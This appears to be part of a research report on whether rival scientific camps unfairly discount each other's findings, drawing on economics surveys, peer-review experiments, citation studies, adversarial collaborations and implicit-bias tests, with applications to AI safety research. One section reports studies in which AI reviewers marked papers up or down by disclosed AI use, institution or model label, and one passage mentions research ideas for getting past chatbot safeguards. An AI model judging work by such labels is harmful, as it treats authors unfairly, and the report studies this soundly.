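The statement about the gender gap does show the pattern that honest updating predicts. Participants saw it attributed to either Carmen Reinhart, a mainstream Harvard economist, or Diane Elson, a less mainstream, left-wing economist and sociologist. Switching from Reinhart to Elson lowered men's agreement by 0.175 points on the five-point scale but left women's almost unchanged. Javdani and Chang suggest that women put ideology aside because the issue affected them personally. But women in economics have direct experience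 of how the profession treats them, so they had less need to rely on the name.

The third test compared participants by political view. Participants placed themselves on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), which Javdani and Chang divided into five groups. The less mainstream people named as sources were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones. Javdani and Chang argue that if mainstream sources are objectively more reliable, that should matter equally to readers of any political view. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and the last column is the first effect minus the second.

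| Reader's politics | Less mainstream name instead of mainstream | No name instead of mainstream | Less mainstream name compared with no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | −0.05 | −0.33 | +0.28 |
| Left | −0.23 | −0.33 | +0.10 |
| Centre | −0.28 | −0.40 | +0.12 |
| Right | −0.32 | −0.34 | +0.02 |
| Far right | −0.36 | −0.39 | +0.03 |

A less mainstream name had nearly eight times as large an effect on the far right as on the far left. Removing the name lowered ratings by a similar amount in all five groups, so the far left could mark statements down, but it hardly did so when the name was replaced with a less mainstream one.

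This is the most persuasive of the three tests. The named people's records were the same for every reader, but readers' reactions varied with their own politics, as one would expect from motivated discounting. This doesn't prove a political motive, because a conservative economist who thinks the evidence favours free markets may honestly trust Marx less, as in Henderson and Gebharter's model. The test also can't show whether the right gave the less mainstream names too little credit or the far left gave them too much.

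The journal version of *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) concludes that economists show both ideological bias and *authority bias*, a tendency to accept a view because an eminent person holds it. The data clearly show that the names affected economists' reactions and that the size of the effect depended on politics. The evidence that those reactions were unjustified is weaker.

### Did the rival's name do any harm?

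The group that saw no names can serve as a baseline, like the unnamed analysts in the experiment on nuclear weapons. On average, agreement was 0.13 standard deviations higher when statements were credited to a less mainstream author than when they were anonymous. Even economists on the far right rated statements credited to people like Marx and Engels no lower than anonymous ones.

By this measure, less mainstream names carried no penalty. They received a bonus, though it was smaller than the large one for mainstream names and almost disappeared among readers on the right. Unequal bonuses are still unfair if the sources are equally reliable. But a reader who favors her own side and judges a rival as she would an unknown source is not rejecting the rival's work. If AI researchers behave the same way, they judge a rival company's safety result no more harshly than an unknown group's.

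The baseline has a flaw, however. Javdani and Chang told the group without names that all the statements came from scholars in economics, and that the names were withheld so that people would judge the content alone. The other participants received no such reminder. The reminder may have made the group without names more critical, which would lower the baseline and hide a penalty on the less mainstream names. Giving everyone the same instructions would have avoided the problem, as would using an obscure economist with no known allegiance as the neutral source.

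Macroeconomists, who study whole economies, were an exception. Their agreement fell by 0.33 standard deviations under a less mainstream name but only 0.20 with no name, as we would expect if they penalized the less mainstream name itself. But with 18 research areas to compare, one such result could be due to chance.

If economists discount claims from the other side, heterodox economists should also agree less with a claim when they see a mainstream name on it. Javdani and Chang looked separately at participants who called themselves heterodox and at those on the far left, and found no such effect in either group. The estimate for the far left was precise enough that any effect is probably small. Perhaps people in a minority camp still respect the leading figures of the field, or are used to reading the other side's work.

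Most of the statements criticised mainstream economics, which suggests another explanation. Such criticism deserves more weight from Ronald Coase, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, than from a Marxist, because Coase seems to be criticising his own side. Unbiased readers of every camp, including heterodox ones, could therefore agree less with a statement under a less mainstream name. This wouldn't explain why the effect was so much larger on the right.

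Javdani and Chang chose statements critical of mainstream economics because they expected these to provoke ideological reactions. They would also have needed statements in favour of mainstream economics to tell whether participants preferred mainstream names or gave more credence to people who argue against their own side. If praise of free markets had gained support when credited to Marx, that would have suggested the second explanation.

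The statements were also opinions, and what an opinion means can depend on who holds it. If Summers says there are alarming signs about the fairness of capitalism, a reader may think of modest reforms, while the same words from Varoufakis may suggest a complete overhaul. Participants who saw different names may therefore have been rating different claims. This is less likely with a measurement, such as how often a model lied in a test. The experiment is a better guide to how AI researchers might react to a rival's broad claims, such as that current safeguards are adequate, than to a rival's measurements.

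### Does training make it worse?

Javdani and Chang (2025), in *Manufacturing ‘Economics’ Minds*, repeated the experiment with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. Agreement again fell when they replaced a mainstream name with a less mainstream one or removed the name altogether. The reaction to less mainstream names was more than twice as strong among PhD students as among undergraduates and master's students. It was also stronger among men and among students on the political right.

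Overall, 67% of the students said they judged arguments only on their substance. The share was 55% among undergraduates, 62% among master's students and 76% among PhD students, according to a summary from the Luxembourg research institute LISER. PhD students, the group most likely to claim they ignored names, also reacted to them most.

Javdani and Chang suggest that longer training may strengthen the bias, or that students who already accept the mainstream view may be more likely to continue to a PhD. The study compared different students at each level rather than following the same people over time, so it can't easily separate these explanations. Knowledge of the field could also explain some of the difference. An undergraduate who has never heard of Anwar Shaikh, one of the heterodox economists in the original survey, has little reason to discount a statement attributed to him. Newcomers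 to AI safety may likewise seem fairer than experienced researchers because they don't yet know who belongs to which camp.

### When the conclusion changes and the name doesn't

Other experimenters have kept a study's method fixed and changed its result. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a fictitious paper to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned a review. Behaviourists used rewards to change how people act, and critics had recently argued that rewarding children for an activity could make them lose interest in it. The paper described an experiment that tested this claim. In one version, the rewarded children ended up doing more of the activity than the others, which supported the behaviourists. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the data so that the rewarded children did less. A third version had the introduction and method but no results.

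The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, where a higher recommendation means the reviewer was more willing to publish.

| Version of the paper | Quality of method | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Results support the reviewer's side | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Results contradict the reviewer's side | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results shown | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The reviewers rated the same method much lower when it led to an unwelcome result. Compared with the version without results, the unwelcome result lowered the recommendation by 1.6 points, while the welcome result did not raise it. This is closer to a true penalty than anything in the economists' overall results.

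An accidental typing error in the paper provided further evidence. It gave the number of children as eight, which could not be divided into the three equal groups the method required. Only three of the 12 reviewers who saw the welcome result noticed the problem, compared with ten of the 14 who saw the unwelcome one. The reviewers who objected were right to do so, but it was unfair that the same mistake usually went unnoticed when reviewers liked the result.

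Mahoney also found almost no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the method. Their agreement score was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement, though they had predicted 0.69. Reviewers' preferences could therefore easily have affected their judgement. This makes inspecting a method less of a safeguard than one might hope, even when specialists do it.

But Mahoney had removed the authors' names and institutions, so the reviewers were not reacting to a rival's name. He also recruited reviewers from only one camp and inferred their beliefs from their connection to the journal. The harsher treatment might therefore reflect a general preference for successful experiments.

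Reviewers do prefer positive results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper. One version reported that a treatment made a difference and the other that it did not. The reviewers found more errors in the second version and gave its method lower marks, although the method was the same in both. Malte Elson and colleagues ran a similar test with 127 conference reviewers, and Discover Magazine's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes the effect they found as real but not huge. This preference is a weaker explanation for Mahoney's results, because his unwelcome version reported a clear effect in the opposite direction rather than no effect.

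Two other experiments come closer to testing rivalry because their participants held different views. In 1975, Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to judge a study comparing the mental health of left-wing student activists with that of other students. Half the copies had the findings reversed. The more liberal psychologists judged the paper more favourably when the activists came out healthier.

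Jonathan Koehler (1993) surveyed parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and sceptics who reject those claims. The scientists rated studies higher when the results agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger when they judged the overall quality of a method than when they answered specific questions, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Asking AI researchers specific questions about a rival's paper might therefore produce fairer reviews than asking how good the paper is overall.

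Koehler also pointed out that this behaviour could be reasonable. If someone has strong grounds for thinking telepathy doesn't exist, a study that reports evidence for it probably contains a mistake, even if they can't identify the mistake. But this doesn't excuse checking only the studies they dislike.

Some of the hostility towards a rival's paper could therefore be a conclusion effect, which hiding the authors' names would not remove.

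### When the names differ in fame

Experiments on prestige do vary the names, and some use real papers and expert reviewers. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017) studied submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. Two reviewers of each paper could see who wrote it and two could not. After adjusting for the scores from reviewers who could not see the names, the study found that the odds of a favourable recommendation from a reviewer who could were 1.6 times as high for papers from famous authors or top universities, and 2.1 times as high for papers from top companies.

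This is useful evidence about AI because the reviewers came from a neighbouring field and many AI safety results come from famous companies. On average, a company's name helped its papers. But the comparison doesn't separate reviewers who worked for competing companies from other reviewers, so direct competitors could still have judged those papers more harshly.

Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of fame on peer review using a finance paper by a Nobel laureate, Vernon Smith, and a little-known colleague. When reviewers saw only the colleague's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only Smith's. The reviewers had no obvious reason to consider either man a rival, so this is an effect of prestige, not discounting of rivals, but it is large enough to be mistaken for rivalry.

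### AI systems as reviewers

AI models now help to review scientific papers, and labels can affect their judgements too. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and changed only the section that says how the authors used AI. Six AI reviewers rated the versions, and all six gave lower average ratings when the section said AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said an AI agent had run the experiments under supervision. Disclosing AI help with writing or code made no significant difference. The study was preliminary and used only one wording for most levels of AI use. How a paper was made may also be real evidence about its quality.

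The findings on prestige are mixed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, report that two AI reviewers favoured prestigious institutions, although Leysen and colleagues note that not every such study has found this. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better, including ideas for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. They added the names of famous laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the ideas that had worked less well, and report that the names did not mislead the model. Unlike ordinary AI reviewers, however, this model had been trained on the outcomes of thousands of earlier experiments.

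The result closest to rivalry comes from Saraf and colleagues (2025), whose study Leysen and colleagues summarise. AI judges gave a text higher scores when a label attributed it to Claude, Anthropic's model, and lower scores when the label attributed it to Google's Gemini, regardless of which model had written it. This source effect could come from the two models' reputations in the judges' training data rather than from a preference for one's own side.

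## Do peer review, citations and joint tests show rivals being marked down?

The economists who took Javdani and Chang's survey had nothing to lose by agreeing with a Marxist, whereas a scientist who reviews a competitor's paper may lose a grant, an argument or credit for a discovery. Records of how scientists review and cite each other's work can therefore show rivalry that a survey would miss. They are also harder to interpret, because nobody assigns authors' names to papers at random, and a review may be harsh because the paper is bad.

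### When a competitor's success costs money

In peer review, a journal asks specialists in a paper's subject to judge it before publication, so the reviewers often compete with the authors. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) recreated this situation in a laboratory, using pictures instead of papers.

The study's 144 participants drew pictures on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round, each participant also scored three pictures by other people from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for their artists. In one version, every displayed picture earned a fixed sum. In the competitive version, the artists whose pictures were displayed shared the reward, so each additional displayed picture left less for the others.

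Competition made the reviews less fair and reduced agreement between reviewers. In *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, published in The Conversation, one of the experimenters explains that some reviewers deliberately gave low scores to pictures submitted to the same exhibition as their own. The experimenters also asked 620 people outside the game, who had nothing at stake, to rate the pictures' quality. Competitive reviewers rejected more pictures, but the displayed ones were no better on average because the reviewers had turned away more of the good ones. Competition did make the pictures more varied and innovative.

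This design separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of quality better than any journal's records can. The experimenters controlled the reward, and the reviewers didn't know the artists' names, so neither reputation nor dislike can explain the unfairness. People who choose the same exhibition might have similar tastes and spot faults in each other's work more quickly, but they would also do so when the reward was fixed.

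However, the experiment measured what reviewers reported, not what they believed. Someone who gives a competitor's picture a 3 may privately think it deserves a 7, which would be strategic marking rather than discounting. This difference matters for AI safety because a company could publicly dismiss a competitor's finding and quietly fix the same flaw in its own model. A picture is also easier to mark down unfairly than a safety test, because a reviewer of a safety test has to give reasons that an editor can check.

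### Reviewers who know the authors

In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. The journal publishes any study it considers scientifically valid, regardless of importance. Reviewers could see who had written each manuscript. The team scored each recommendation from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept".

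Teplitskiy and colleagues used a network of 1.8 million scientists, linked by joint papers, to measure how close each reviewer was to the authors they reviewed. A reviewer who had written a paper with any of the authors was at distance 1. A co-author of a co-author was at distance 2, and everyone further away counted as distance 3.

Across all the manuscripts, each extra step of distance between reviewer and author lowered the first-round review score by 0.195 points. But editors may send better papers to closer reviewers, so Teplitskiy and colleagues compared reviewers of the same manuscript. The effect fell to 0.088 points per step, or 0.107 after they adjusted for reviewers' prominence. About half of the apparent favouritism came from which papers went to which reviewers.

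The remaining effect is small on average, about an eighth of the typical spread in scores, but it could matter to an author. In a statistical model, a co-author had a 7.1% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20.4% for the most distant reviewers. Even so, closeness and prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores between reviewers of the same manuscript. Reviewers disagreed so much for other reasons that their agreement score was only 0.19.

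Comparing reviewers of the same manuscript controls for its quality, but it can't show which reviewer was right. Close reviewers may have been too generous, or distant ones too harsh. Unlike the experiment on nuclear weapons, this study has no neutral baseline to settle the question.

Distance in the network is also a poor measure of rivalry. Most scientists at distance 3 are probably strangers to the authors, with no reason to wish them ill. But two laboratories competing to make the same discovery may be run by people who once worked together.

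Teplitskiy and colleagues considered three explanations for the pattern. Reviewers might do favours for friends, share their friends' taste in what is interesting, or belong to the same *school of thought*, a group that agrees on disputed questions of theory and method. PLOS ONE told reviewers to ignore how interesting a paper was, which should limit the influence of taste. It also accepted about 70% of submissions and had no limit on space, so reviewers gained little by helping a friend or blocking a competitor. Reviewers at distance 2 were still kinder than those at distance 3, although neither group had much reason to do the authors a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that schools of thought probably play a major part, but that some favouritism surely occurs.

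On this view, the bias may not involve hostility. Some neuroscientists, for example, study individual neurons, while others think this misses what happens when networks of neurons interact. A reviewer from one group may honestly doubt a method that the other group takes for granted. Reviewers close to the authors may also understand an unusual method better and so raise fewer mistaken objections.

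If shared standards explain the pattern, hiding authors' names would not remove it, and experiments with blind review have had inconsistent results. A reviewer in the ethics camp could then give a safety paper a lower score without knowing who wrote it. Barring the authors' close colleagues from reviewing would not solve this either. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the network, so that an editor can see which objections depend on assumptions that only one group shares.

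### Reviewers whom the authors tried to exclude

Many journals let authors name people who should not review their paper. The people named are the closest thing to known rivals in a journal's records. Editors sometimes ask them to review the paper anyway, so their reviews can be studied.

*Effect of Recommendations from Reviewers Suggested or Excluded by Authors* (Moore, Neilson and Siegel, 2011) examined whether reviewers were harsher when authors had asked to exclude them. It used data from a kidney journal that Neilson and his fellow editors ran. Authors had asked to exclude someone on 21% of the manuscripts sent for review between April 2007 and September 2009, and editors assigned an excluded reviewer to a quarter of those. The paper compared 41 recommendations by excluded reviewers with the median recommendation of the other reviewers of the same manuscript. The excluded reviewer was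 harsher in 42.5% of cases and kinder in 25%. The difference was statistically significant, but the results don't suggest that excluded reviewers rejected manuscripts automatically.

They also looked at how the same people had reviewed other manuscripts, and found that these reviewers were not harsh in general. The harshness therefore came from the combination of reviewer and paper, since comparison with others who had read the same text ruled out weak manuscripts as the cause.

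The effect was larger at PLOS ONE. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same set of manuscripts as the network study. Authors had opposed particular reviewers on 1,902 manuscripts, but only 49 of these were reviewed by an opposed reviewer. In the 42 cases that allowed a direct comparison, opposed reviewers scored the manuscript 0.80 points lower than reviewers chosen by the editor, which is most of the way from "minor revision" to "major revision".

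Reviewers chosen by the editor provide a rough neutral baseline here, which the network study lacked. Reviewers whom the authors had suggested gave scores 0.22 points higher than those chosen by the editor. The penalty from opponents was more than three times the bonus from suggested reviewers, though the estimate of the penalty rests on far fewer manuscripts. The bonus is well established elsewhere. AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review* analyzed more than 35,000 submissions to the publisher's own physics journals in 2024 and 2025. Suggested reviewers recommended rejection 12% of the time, compared with 18% for editor-chosen reviewers of the same manuscripts.

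These comparisons are the best evidence from real peer review that some opponents mark each other down, but they don't show that the low scores were undeserved. Authors may exclude someone because of a feud, because they fear a competitor will steal their idea, or because that person has already found a serious flaw in their work and might be the only reviewer who knows where to look. Editors overrode the authors' wishes on only 78 of the 1,902 PLOS ONE manuscripts, and may have done so when they thought a paper needed that critic.

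The quality of a criticism can help show whether the critic is fair or hostile. PLOS ONE editors could rate each reviewer's report, and a supplement to *Should journals allow authors to suggest reviewers?* gives their ratings for 35 reports by opposed reviewers. On average, editors rated these about as highly as reports by other reviewers. This is weak evidence that the opposed reviewers were doing honest work, because there were few reports and the editors knew who had written them. A stronger test would be to have other specialists check each objection without knowing who had made it.

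A less informative comparison comes from a study described in *Reviewers Can Help Get Your Paper Published*. Lowell Goldsmith and colleagues looked at 228 submissions to a dermatology journal in 2003 and found that the odds of acceptance were twice as high when authors had excluded reviewers as when they had not. These authors may have avoided hostile rivals, or they may have been experienced scientists, who know their field well enough to name their opponents and may also write better papers. The study can't separate the effect of rivalry from that of quality because it compared different manuscripts.

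It is also unclear how often one hostile review gets a paper rejected. Moore and colleagues found no sign that excluded reviewers had changed editors' decisions, but with so few cases they could easily have missed an effect. Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, found that when reviewers bring different viewpoints to a paper and leave its merits uncertain, editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer. If that is common, a single hostile reviewer could greatly reduce a paper's chances of acceptance.

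### Who cites whom in the dispute over salt

After a paper is published, other scientists decide whether to cite it, and their choices are public. Health authorities have long advised people to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure. Critics reply that the benefit to the whole population is unproven and that eating very little salt may be harmful.

In *Why do we think we know what we know?*, Ludovic Trinquart, David Merritt Johns and Sandro Galea (2016) collected 269 reports, published between 1978 and 2014, on whether eating less salt improves health. They judged that 54% supported the claim, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. A report was 1.51 times as likely to cite a given earlier report if the two reached similar conclusions.

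Quality alone can't easily explain this preference, because if both sides agreed about which studies were good, both would cite them. But they may apply different standards. Someone who trusts only randomised trials will cite different work from someone who also accepts studies that follow people's diets over many years, and the two kinds of study may produce different results.

A missing citation may also mean only that the writer hadn't read the paper. To cite a report, a writer must first know about it and then choose to mention it:

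chance of citing = chance of knowing the report × chance of mentioning it if known

Suppose a writer knows 60% of her own side's reports and 40% of the other side's, because she hears about work from colleagues who mostly agree with her. If she cites half of the reports she knows from each side, she will cite 30% of her own side's reports and 20% of the other's. That ratio of 1.5 is almost exactly what Trinquart and colleagues found. A second writer who knows 60% of the reports on each side, but cites half of those from her own side and a third of those from the other, will produce the same figures. Only the second writer treats the two sides differently once she knows about their work.

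Citation counts can also hide discounting, because a scientist who cites rivals only to dismiss their work would look open-minded. About two-thirds of the 269 reports were comments, letters or reviews rather than new studies or guidelines, and letter writers often cite a paper only to criticise it.

*Systematic reviews* provide more useful evidence. Researchers conducting one search for all the studies on a question and choose which to include by stated rules, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaving one out. Trinquart and colleagues examined ten systematic reviews on salt, which together used 48 original studies. If one review included a study, the chance that another also included it was only 27%. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in date or in the exact question. Readers can check whether the stated rules exclude weak studies or merely unwelcome ones, which they can't do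 with an ordinary list of references.

### A division among economics departments

Researchers can also use citations to identify camps without classifying the papers' conclusions. American macroeconomists often distinguish "freshwater" departments, such as Chicago and Minnesota, from "saltwater" ones on the coasts, such as Harvard and Berkeley. By reputation, freshwater economists have more faith that markets correct themselves, while saltwater economists see more need for government action in a recession.

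Ali Sina Önder and Marko Terviö (2015), in *Is Economics a House Divided?*, tested whether citations between leading institutions followed the supposed division into freshwater and saltwater camps. They looked for the split into two equal groups with the fewest citations between them. A search like this always finds some division, because there are so many possible splits that one will have unusually few citations across it by luck. Twenty departments, for instance, can be split into two groups of ten in 92,378 ways. Önder and Terviö therefore compared their result with the strongest split they would expect if citation habits had no common pattern. The real division was much stronger, matched the supposed camps, and remained stable over time, though it varied between fields of economics.

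This is good evidence that camps existed, but we can learn little from it about whether they treated each other unfairly. Economists hire people trained in departments like their own, invite them to seminars, work on similar problems and cite the papers they know. Chicago economists might have ignored a Harvard paper because they distrusted Harvard, because they were working on something else, or because they had never seen it. The analysis also has no separate measure of how good each paper was. The co-authorship patterns among AI safety and ethics researchers have the same weakness.

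To find discounting in citations, a researcher would have to start with papers that the other camp had definitely read, since a missing citation could otherwise mean they didn't know about the paper. Peer reviewers know the manuscripts they review, so one could compare how often rival and neutral reviewers of the same manuscript cite it after publication. Rivals might still cite it less because they honestly disagree with its method.

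### When opponents design the test together

An adversarial collaboration deals with both problems in advance. The opponents know about the result because they helped to plan the study, and they agree on the method before they know which side the result will favour. The most prominent recent example concerns consciousness.

According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system influence each other as a whole. Its supporters expect to find the brain activity underlying consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important part in this.

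*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports a study that supporters of both theories helped to design. They fixed their predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, or with electrodes in patients who already had them implanted for medical reasons.

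Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised while the image was visible. Supporters of workspace theory predicted that the front of the brain would carry information about what the person saw, and would show a brief burst of activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

The consortium concluded that the results supported some predictions of each theory and seriously challenged both. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image lasted, but the consortium did not find the predicted sustained synchronisation between them. The front of the brain carried information about the kind of image, but not about some details, such as which way a face was turned. There was generally no second burst of activity when the image vanished.

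Each side stressed its successes. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed to the lasting activity at the back of the brain, and suggested that the electrodes had covered too little of that area to detect the synchronisation. Supporters of workspace theory pointed to the information at the front, and suggested that participants might hardly have noticed when an image disappeared. Either explanation may be right, but both sides had approved the method beforehand, and each gave the method's weaknesses more weight where its own prediction had failed.

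The agreement also did little to constrain people outside the study. In September 2023, three months after the consortium first presented its results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that presented it as a leading and well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's central ideas. The criticism may be fair, but the signatories had not agreed to the test beforehand, so they were free to question its relevance once the results were known.

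Planning the test together narrowed the dispute, because neither side could easily claim that the other had invented the data or chosen the analysis after seeing the results. But we don't know how much it reduced discounting, because no comparable group read the same findings from a study that only one side had run.

Another collaboration ended in agreement. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income passed about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off among the unhappiest fifth or so of people and kept rising for most others. The 2010 study's measure of happiness couldn't distinguish well between people who were already fairly happy.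 Both men accepted this explanation, perhaps because it showed why each had found what he did, whereas each side in the consciousness study had a whole theory to defend.

Future collaborations could measure discounting directly if the opponents also agreed beforehand on how much each outcome should change their minds. Suppose both sides accept that a predicted brain signal has an 80% chance of appearing if a theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. If the signal doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A supporter who began 90% confident in the theory should then be about 72% confident. If she drops only to 88%, she has given the result less weight than she agreed to.

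She might reply that the equipment probably missed the signal. But the agreed 80% already allowed for that possibility, so she would need to show that something unexpected had gone wrong. Her opponent has to meet the same standard when a result goes against him. People who disagree about the risks of AI have already taken part in a joint forecasting study, so recording such numbers is practical. These numbers would reveal discounting only among people who had signed the agreement, however, and most readers of a safety result will not have signed it.

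## How is hostility between groups measured, and does it predict discounting?

An agreement made in advance can expose discounting only among the people who signed it. To study everyone else, researchers could measure how much rival groups dislike each other. This approach assumes that people who dislike a source will also discount what it publishes, which needs testing.

Political scientists have long measured hostility between groups, often between Democrats and Republicans in the United States. They call the gap between people's warmth towards their own group and their dislike of the opposing one *affective polarization*. They measure it by asking people how they feel about each group, timing their reactions, and observing whom they reward or trust with money.

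### Timing people's reactions

The simplest measure is a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate each group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). But people can hide feelings they are ashamed of or misjudge what they feel, as many economists in Javdani and Chang's survey seem to have done.

With an *implicit measure*, researchers infer people's attitudes from their reaction times instead of asking for their opinions. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. *The Brief Implicit Association Test* (2009) presented a version with a third as many trials.

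*Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* (Nosek, Bar-Anan and colleagues, 2014) describes how the brief test works for political attitudes. After a practice round, the screen names two categories, "Democrats" and "Good". Pictures representing the two parties and pleasant or unpleasant words then appear one at a time. As quickly as she can, the participant presses one key if the item belongs to either named category and another if it doesn't. If she presses the wrong key, a red X appears and the clock keeps running until she corrects herself. After 20 items, the named categories change to "Republicans" and "Good" for another 20, and then she repeats both rounds. Other participants do the rounds in the opposite order, so that practice doesn't favour either party.

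Someone who thinks well of Democrats finds it easy to use the same key for Democrats and for good words. When good words share a key with Republicans instead, the pairing feels less natural and she slows down. The *D-score* turns this slowing into a number:

D = (M₂ − M₁) / SD

Here M₁ is her average response time when "Good" goes with Republicans, M₂ is her average when it goes with Democrats, and SD is the standard deviation of all her response times in the two rounds. Suppose she averages 700 milliseconds with Republicans and 780 with Democrats, and the standard deviation is 250. Her D-score is (780 − 700)/250, or 0.32. The positive score means she prefers Republicans.

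The formula divides by the standard deviation because slow responders tend to have bigger gaps between rounds. Another participant might have a gap of 160 milliseconds, but if her times also vary twice as much, she gets the same 0.32. The standard deviation covers both rounds together, which keeps D between −2 and 2 when the rounds have the same number of items. Suppose a participant takes exactly 700 milliseconds on every item in one round and exactly 780 in the other. Every response is 40 milliseconds from the overall average of 740, so the standard deviation is 40 and D is 80/40, the maximum of 2.

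Nosek and colleagues also recommend rules for cleaning the data. They drop the first four items of each round and any response that took more than 10 seconds. They treat times below 400 milliseconds as 400 and times above 2,000 as 2,000, and they average the D-scores from the two pairs of rounds. They exclude people who answered more than a tenth of the items in under 300 milliseconds, which is too fast for someone following the instructions.

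A D-score shows only a preference between two groups. A person who likes Republicans and is indifferent to Democrats can get the same score as one who is indifferent to Republicans and hates Democrats, although only the second is hostile. A thermometer can distinguish the two because it records a separate rating for each group.

Small details of the procedure also affect the results. In one version of the test, the label on the screen was "Bad" instead of "Good", though participants sorted the same items with the same keys. Their scores had a correlation of 0.36 with their stated political orientation, compared with 0.53 in the usual version (1 would be a perfect correlation). Nosek and colleagues could not explain the difference.

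### What the test found about Democrats and Republicans

*Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (Iyengar and Westwood, 2015) reports results from 1,971 American adults who took the brief test in 2012. Republicans averaged a D-score of 0.27, Democrats −0.23 and Independents −0.02. The same people also took a version about race, in which a positive score meant a preference for white people. White participants averaged 0.16 and black participants −0.09.

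Iyengar and Westwood compared these gaps using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. It was 0.95 for the parties and 0.61 for race. On the feeling thermometer, it was 1.72 for the parties.

Even with a d of 0.95, the two parties' scores overlap a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Republican would score higher than a randomly chosen Democrat about 75% of the time. For the thermometer, the figure is about 89%.

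People expressed even more party hostility when asked than their reaction times showed, so the reaction times did not uncover hidden hostility. Part of the difference may be noise, because an imprecise test makes groups look more alike than they are. But Iyengar and Westwood also point out that Americans face a strong social norm against open racism and none against saying they dislike the other party. AI researchers may be more guarded than voters, because scientists are supposed to judge work on its merits. An implicit measure might therefore be more useful for studying them.

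The correlation between D-scores and thermometer ratings was only 0.42. The more hostile of two people on one measure would often be the less hostile on the other, so whether a study finds that hostility predicts discounting could depend on which measure it used.

### The scholarship task

Iyengar and Westwood next tested whether party loyalty affected a nonpolitical decision. They told participants that an anonymous donor had given $30,000 for a scholarship and that the selection committee could not decide between two finalists. Participants read short résumés of the two high-school students and chose a winner. One student was president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans. Each had a randomly assigned grade average of 3.5 or 4.0, so the two were sometimes equally qualified and sometimes not.

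About 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans chose the student from their own party. The table shows the estimated chance that they chose the student from the other party.

| Whose grades were better | Democrats choosing the Republican | Republicans choosing the Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| The other party's student | 30% | 15% |
| Neither | 21% | 21% |
| Their own party's student | 14% | 21% |

Iyengar and Westwood found no statistically significant effect of grades and concluded that partisanship "simply trumped academic excellence". Grades did matter in a parallel task where students differed in race instead of party. White participants had a 64% chance of choosing the white student when his grades were better, 42% when the two students' grades were equal and 29% when his were worse.

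Of the experiments described so far, the scholarship task comes closest to testing whether people reject a rival regardless of quality. It varied both the student's side and a measure of merit that didn't depend on that side, as the rating model requires.

However, the evidence that people ignored merit is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Democrats chose the Republican 30% of the time when his grades were better and 14% when they were worse. The published tests compared partisans with Independents rather than comparing these two figures, but a rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference at about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time, so Democrats probably gave some weight to grades. Republicans showed no such pattern, but only 120 of them did this task.

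A choice between two candidates also can't easily distinguish a reader who ignores quality from one who applies a large fixed penalty. In the earlier example, a neutral paper of quality 5 scored 50. A rival's paper of quality 7 would score 44 from the reader with the fixed penalty and 32 from the reader who ignores quality, so both would choose the neutral paper. At quality 9, the rival's paper would score 56 from the first reader and still 32 from the second, so only the first would choose it. Their choices differ only when the rival's work is better by more than the penalty, and a half-point difference in grades may have been too small for that.

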